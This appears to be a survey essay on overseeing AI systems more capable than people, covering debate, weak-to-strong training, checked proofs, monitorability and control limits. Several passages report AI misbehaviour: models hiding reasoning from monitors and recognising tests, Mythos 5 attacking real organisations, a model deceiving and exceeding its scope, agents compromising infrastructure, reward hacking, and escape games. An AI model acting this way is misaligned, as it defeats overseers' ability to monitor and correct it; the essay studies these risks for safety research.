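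The protocol also rejects some true claims. An honest prover is sure to win only with a *stable* argument, meaning one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so if each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent. But a proof with 1,000 essential steps could be certain to fail even if each step had only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, because it might be that exactly one step is always wrong. The estimator can defeat such a proof even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that future systems might use Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

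For example, an earlier version of their own paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the flaw survived until three of the six authors found and fixed it. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

### What human judges may get wrong

These theorems assume that the judge's verdict is reliable. Irving and colleagues gave several reasons why it might not be. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may lose track of a long debate even if every step is simple. They may also have to approve steps that contain words they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of a "free functor" can still accept that there is only one, if both debaters agree that it is a "left adjoint" and that left adjoints are unique. But it is unclear how reliably people can do this, especially when one debater is trying to insert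 a false step. Some judgments also depend on concepts that nobody can reduce to rules, or on weighing many kinds of evidence at once.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, the idea of building organisms from mirror-image molecules. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

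Debate helped, but the judges still did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The debates were short, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and longer ones might help more. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Worryingly, when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, minorities that started out right switched to the wrong answer more often than minorities that started out wrong switched to the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

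AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3 to 79.0 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. An AI critic helped a weaker AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairs of models met both conditions. In the other two, the judge did much less checking after reading a critique. Where criticism helped, one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, which is encouraging for overseers with little time.

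### Success across a 400-point gap

None of this shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer grows. Engels and colleagues tried to measure that with four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers have to identify and vote out a player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the debater who is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

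The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. They plotted both ratings against the model's general ability, fitted lines, and used them to estimate how often people would succeed in overseeing a system 400 points above them in general ability.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
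|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the model hiding flaws faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

A judge who picks at random in Debate is right half the time, which makes the figure for Debate look much better than the others. In all four games, an overseer 400 points behind would therefore do little good or usually fail.

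These are estimates from fitted lines, and the games are simple. The models acted deceptively because they were told to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their back doors worked, and their working back doors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. That advantage would disappear once every model could write a working back door. On the other hand, the back doors were often obvious to people, and a real attacker could spread one across many files, as the XZ Utils attacker did.

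The estimates already assume that people use the best available chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that oversees a stronger one still. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest version of the model, both kinds of rating rise one for one with general ability. If D is the total gap, n the number of steps and A the overseer's advantage over a system of equal ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

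[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

Take a system 800 points above the only model that people trust.

| Steps | Success if overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Success if they have no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 0.2% |

A chain of four makes success more than three times as likely when the checker has the advantage, though it still fails two times out of three. Without that advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. On this model, overseers do best to choose tasks and rules that favour the checker before building a chain.

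The calculation treats the steps as independent, which may be optimistic because a model that deceived its overseer at one step would be the overseer at the next. A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Even if the process succeeded 99 percent of the time, there would be about an even chance of at least one failure in 69 generations.

### Weak teachers and strong students

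Overseers also have to train systems on tasks where their own judgments are often wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by having a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the answers to a set of language tasks. They then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. With an adjustment that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher. They measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the student scores 75 percent, but the student would have scored 90 percent with perfect labels, the training has recovered half the gap. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

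A student can outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because they don't form a pattern worth learning. If a teacher mislabels one answer in five at random, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is probably the right one. If the teacher makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, the student can learn the mistake as a rule.

Theorists have since tried to explain where the student's extra ability comes from. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the process as drawing out features from knowledge the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) emphasizes what the model learned before the weak teacher was involved. If that is right, a weak overseer's labels mostly show a model which of its existing abilities to use. This helps with tasks the model already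 understands, but it helps much less if the model understands what its overseers want but has learned to give them what they will approve.

Carro and colleagues review two 2026 studies that combined weak teachers with debate. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which made them more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They found that training with debate reduced it compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

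### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics is the best current test of whether people can check work they couldn't have done. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its internal models that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space, must map some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space into itself. The model built an operator that doesn't. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but the paper is five pages long. An expert can read it in days, so the proof was far easier to check than to find. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that it also passed a computer check.

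Independent checkers didn't have to rely on Anthropic either. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the Lean version from scratch and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. The group also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a correct proof about those would not have been new.

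The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November is at the other extreme. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days and leave no time to think. There is no readable paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

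Yet mathematicians trust the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks and doesn't understand the proof, is "more confident that this proof is correct" than he has been about any other proof he has encountered. His confidence is reasonable, because reviewers of an ordinary long proof get tired and skip steps, while a checking program doesn't.

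People still have to check a fairly small but very important part of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed eight days before the release. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks each step? Computers can answer the second and third, and running several independently written kernels makes such an exploit unlikely to succeed. But someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the informal one.

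For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because Lean's shared library already contained a definition that mathematicians had reviewed before the proof existed. But Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October, the code didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. The checker worked correctly in those cases, but a reader who relied on it alone would have been misled about 13 percent of the time.

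The same difficulty would be worse in a proof that an AI system is safe, since nobody has precisely defined harm. The proof might have no errors but rely on a definition that leaves out whatever goes wrong.

A checked proof can also leave people with very little understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles for the field, says that mathematicians value proofs for both certainty and understanding. The Riemann proof has so far given them certainty but little understanding. Alpöge, who guided the model, admits to "little mastery" of the theory behind the decisive steps and warns that his summary of the model's part may make no sense. Mathematicians who don't understand a proof can't easily tell which of its ideas would work elsewhere. Similarly, an overseer who approves a plan because a checker accepted it may not know what to do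 when circumstances change.

AI systems can also help people check work. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Nobody could have read 940 pages carefully in that time, but an expert can check one page to see whether a reported problem is real.

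### Could people follow any explanation in the end?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. On this view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but it couldn't have ideas that are permanently beyond us.

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument from computing. Very simple machines can do only some kinds of calculation, but a machine past a fairly low threshold can do any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think people crossed a comparable threshold long ago, and that language, printing and the internet have since let many people work together as one larger system. They also point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates now learn it with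 brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees, which can't learn quantum mechanics however long anyone teaches them. But it assumes we have as much time as the explanation needs. Universality guarantees that a person working through a computer's calculation would get the same answer, but the answer could come too late to be useful. A person who carried out one simple step every second would take 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps a second does in one second. Matching one second of work by hardware a million times faster would take 32 million years.

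People would rarely need to repeat every step, because good explanations are much shorter than the work behind them. The quantum mechanics course, for example, leaves out all the failed theories. But we don't know whether every important result has such an explanation. The queen sacrifice in Barak and Edelman's example may have no justification shorter than an exponentially large tree of replies and counter-replies. The Riemann proof may have a short explanation, and Alpöge suspects that most of the proof's length is unnecessary. But Torres reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas.

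Dividing the work among many people would help somewhat. Three hundred mathematicians could each read 200 pages of a 60,000-page proof, though each would understand only a small part of it, and someone would have to put the parts together. Debate also saves time, since the judge follows only one line of argument, but the judge has to trust the debaters to have found the point that matters.

Mathematicians can wait for an explanation of the Riemann proof because nothing dangerous happens while they work on it, but an overseer who has to approve a system's plan by the end of the week doesn't have time to wait for one.

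## If headroom is large: what overseers can no longer do

Extra time helps an overseer only if an explanation exists that they could follow. Yudkowsky has long argued that people supervising a superintelligence would often have no such explanation, because the system would plan far better than they could and know things they didn't. His argument assumes large headroom in the fields that matter, since no system can do much better than people at something they already do almost perfectly.

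### Knowing the result but not the moves

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves, Yudkowsky argues in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a 2015 article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. A weaker player therefore can't predict a stronger one in detail. But Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and could expect it to beat almost anyone. Yudkowsky calls this state Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the article *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program gets more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome.

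Uncertainty about a champion's next move differs from ordinary ignorance, because a player can still expect the champion to win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that a player facing an opponent who picks at random among reasonable-looking moves would be just as unsure of the next move, but would also be unsure who was going to win.

The size of the effect depends on headroom. *What is Vinge's principle?* limits the claim to "rich" domains, where perfect decisions are out of reach. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, so an overseer can list every move a perfect player might make, even if the player is a superintelligence.

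Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, but a modern language model's goals emerge from training, and developers infer them from its behavior. If they infer wrongly, they can be fairly confident that a much better planner will achieve something, but not that it will be what they wanted.

Overseers can lose the ability to predict a system long before it surpasses them. Arbital's article notes that an AI might search options that people rarely consider and still be less competent than they are overall. For example, nobody predicted that the café agent in Stockholm would order 3,000 rubber gloves, though the order took no exceptional intelligence.

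### Designs that rely on unknown facts

Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in some domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, but the novice still knows that the program won't knock the board over, because the rules of chess limit what it can do. A system with internet access and a bank account can take many more actions, and nobody has listed them all.

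A plan may also work because of facts the overseer doesn't know. Yudkowsky's example is the design of an air conditioner sent back a thousand years. A skilled smith might manage to follow the drawings and check every joint, but could not tell that cold air would come out, because the machine relies on a fact nobody knew at the time, that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

How often this would happen to a modern overseer depends on how many useful facts remain undiscovered. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday objects very well, so a household machine based on entirely new physics seems unlikely. Biology, psychology and computer security are more worrying. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the symmetry that broke it, and a plan that depended on such a weakness could have looked harmless to all of them.

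The smith's one good option is to build the machine, switch it on and feel the air. People can safely try many things they don't understand if the trial is small and they can undo its effects. But a trial doesn't help much if an AI system behaves well during it and differently afterwards.

### Which task fails first

Anticipating what the system will do is the first of an overseer's three tasks to fail, because the overseer can no longer predict particular actions once the system is better than the overseer at a task with plenty of headroom. The overseer can still establish limits that hold whatever the system does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to agents that design their own successors. The designer has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do, so any guarantee has to cover every possibility. Similarly, a café owner who can't guess what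 an agent will buy can still be sure that it won't spend more than $500 a week if the bank refuses any payment that would take the week's total above that.

How far a system can surpass people before they can no longer judge its work varies widely by field. With formal proofs, a gap of almost any size is manageable. But where people already struggle to judge a colleague's work, as with a ten-year strategy, even a slight advantage would make their approval weak evidence that the system's work is good.

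Stopping the system takes the least intelligence, because a person can cut the power without understanding what the machine was doing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The company also trains models without internet access, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. In 35 seconds, a system that thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person would do about six minutes to an hour of human work.

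The longer delay in stopping a system usually comes before anyone gives the instruction, as it did at OpenAI in July. The ability to stop it is therefore of little use to overseers who can't tell that something is wrong.

Failure to stop a system is also harder to recover from. Overseers can compensate for slightly worse forecasts by being more careful, but if a system disables its off switch or copies itself elsewhere, they may not get another chance. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that people therefore have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

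### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responds to that essay, starting with a long list of agreements. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He also expects no strong consensus about the danger until such systems pose a meaningful risk every year, and thinks the world might respond badly even then.

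Much of the disagreement is about what happens before such systems exist. Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it becomes impossible to manage. He argues that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also thinks that in almost every field, evaluating research is much easier than producing it, so people could use an AI system's ideas without having to trust the system.

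METR's estimate that AI has helped to nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic is close to what Christiano had in mind in the first of these predictions. OpenAI has adopted a plan much like his. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem.

Early help may not be enough, however, because the same systems also speed up work on making AI more capable. Suppose that without AI's help, it would take four years to get from the first systems that are useful for alignment research to the first that nobody can control. If AI doubles the speed of all research, this takes two years, and researchers complete four years' worth of alignment work in that time, the same as they would have without AI. If capabilities research is still twice as fast, they complete six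 years' worth if AI triples the speed of alignment research, but only three if it makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast.

Christiano's argument allows for large headroom, but it depends on progress being gradual and on AI helping alignment at least as much as it helps everything else. There is some reason to doubt the second condition. Researchers trying to make a model better at mathematics get a clear score within hours, while those trying to make it honest have to work out whether a higher score means the model is more honest or understands the test better.

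The same difficulty limits his point about evaluation. Overseers can easily confirm that a proposed method has exposed a lie if someone can show that the statement was false. But if the method finds no lies, the model may be honest or the method may be poor. Evaluating alignment research is probably still easier than producing it, but the difference is smaller than in mathematics and depends on having tests that a model can't recognize as tests.

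### Letting each generation oversee the next

Another proposal is a chain of overseers, in which each generation of AI checks the next. This could work however large the total headroom is, provided each step is small and the checker has an advantage over the system it checks.

Overseers also need time to check each new generation. If a thorough check takes four months and a new generation arrives every six, they finish with two months to spare. If progress doubles in speed but the check still takes four months, a new generation arrives every three months, a month before they have finished checking the last one. AI can speed up some of the checking, but developers would then be relying on a system that nobody has fully checked.

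Vinge's Principle applies here too, since neither people nor the older system can list everything the newer one will do. Instead, they have to establish something general about it, such as that it reports its actions truthfully. Nobody can prove such a claim about current models, and tests cover only a sample of situations.

### Allowing only work that people can check

Overseers could instead confine the strongest systems to work that can be formally checked, such as mathematical proofs and programs that a checker can verify against a specification. This is the only one of these proposals in which the check itself doesn't weaken as the gap grows.

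The proposal depends on much of the valuable headroom being in checkable work. Mathematics has turned out to have plenty of headroom, and software that provably lacks certain flaws would be worth a great deal. But much of what people hope to get from AI, such as new drugs and better business decisions, has no formal specification. Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" that no output is both safe for people to check and powerful enough to protect the world from other, less careful developers. That may be too strong, since provably secure software would remove some of the ways a dangerous system could do harm.

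Checking the output also doesn't prevent harm during the work. A system might write a correct proof while misusing the computer it runs on. Overseers therefore also have to keep the system confined, which depends on computer security, and AI has become very good at finding security weaknesses.

If progress is fast and headroom is large, companies that accept unchecked work would pull ahead of those that don't. A company could refuse unchecked work for a year or two, but probably not for long unless its rivals also refused it.

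### Stopping at a level people can supervise

OpenAI has proposed a rule of that kind. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

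OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually match the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. It admits this is hard because models behave in new ways at each level of capability. The company also says that it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position.

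A limit would work best if there were a level at which AI was very useful and people could still supervise it, and if progress were slow enough for developers to notice when they reached it. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* doubts the second condition. The commenter argues that the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people, because the methods that produce such a system would probably make it more capable still. Developers also learn how capable a model is only when they test it. If progress doubled in speed, a company that tests every three months could pass the limit by six months of progress at the old pace before finding out.

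Large headroom makes a limit on AI development more necessary and harder to keep. Participants give up little by stopping if systems beyond the limit would be only slightly better, but if those systems could cure diseases or win wars, every participant has a strong reason to cheat, and the others have to be able to detect it. OpenAI has said it will seek compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

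### Monitoring gets harder

*Monitorability* is how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition comes from the *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before their release. In AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

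One such property is that models write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a test of how much models can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Developers have seen related changes in their own tests. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

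This effect of growing capability differs somewhat from the one Yudkowsky describes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, so the monitor may be as intelligent as the system it watches. But it still can't read steps the system never wrote down. Here the overseer lacks evidence more than intelligence, and a smarter monitor would only partly make up for that. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

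### Tests that models recognise

In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model can recognise a test, passing it may be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and their test catches such a model 80 percent of the time and never fails a good one. A pass then lowers the chance to about 2 percent. But if a bad model recognises the test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does, developers learn almost nothing from a pass, which lowers the chance only to 9.7 percent.

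That is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one, and it might behave the same way either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so overseers can't tell from either the 96 or the 43 percent figure how far to discount a good result.

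Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that any of its models has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. But if one did, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case for safety therefore depends heavily on judging the models' character correctly, and it uses tests to do that.

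### A gap, bad training or weak tests

In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The incident was the clearest failure of 2026, and it had little to do with overseers being unable to understand a more intelligent model.

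People easily saw that this was wrong once they looked. The model's answers suggest that it could recognise the harm too, so the fault lay mainly in how training had shaped its behaviour. The open internet connection made that fault dangerous. Capability still mattered, because a much weaker model could not have attempted the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test.

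GPT-6.1 Astra also looks like a case of faulty training. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. A new version in the same model line is unlikely to have become much more capable than its overseers, and the tests caught the problem before release. But the case is still a concern for chains of overseers, because a successor can be less honest than the model before it.

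*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, says that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many existing safety methods would no longer work.

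That last remark is a prediction about a gap. Much of what the sources described as already happening has a more ordinary explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, but as employees, the sources have seen evidence that nobody else has.

The companies have also discussed keeping their best models for internal use and selling access through products for science, mathematics and other work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This seems right, because the agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure were working inside the company.

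According to Mills, the internal models have not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, so these failures came before the situation Yudkowsky fears most. On Christiano's view, this timing is useful because developers can study and correct the faults while they can still recognise them. But it is discouraging that developers have such trouble with systems whose mistakes they can still understand.

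Better experiments could help separate the explanations. Researchers could test the same monitor on models of increasing ability but similar training. If it caught a smaller share of misbehaviour as ability rose, and a stronger monitor with the same evidence restored the earlier detection rate, the gap in ability would be the main problem. Researchers could also give models of equal ability different alignment training. If the rate of misbehaviour changed a lot, including in tests that the models didn't recognise as tests, training would be the main problem, and developers could make progress on it without first limiting their models' capabilities.
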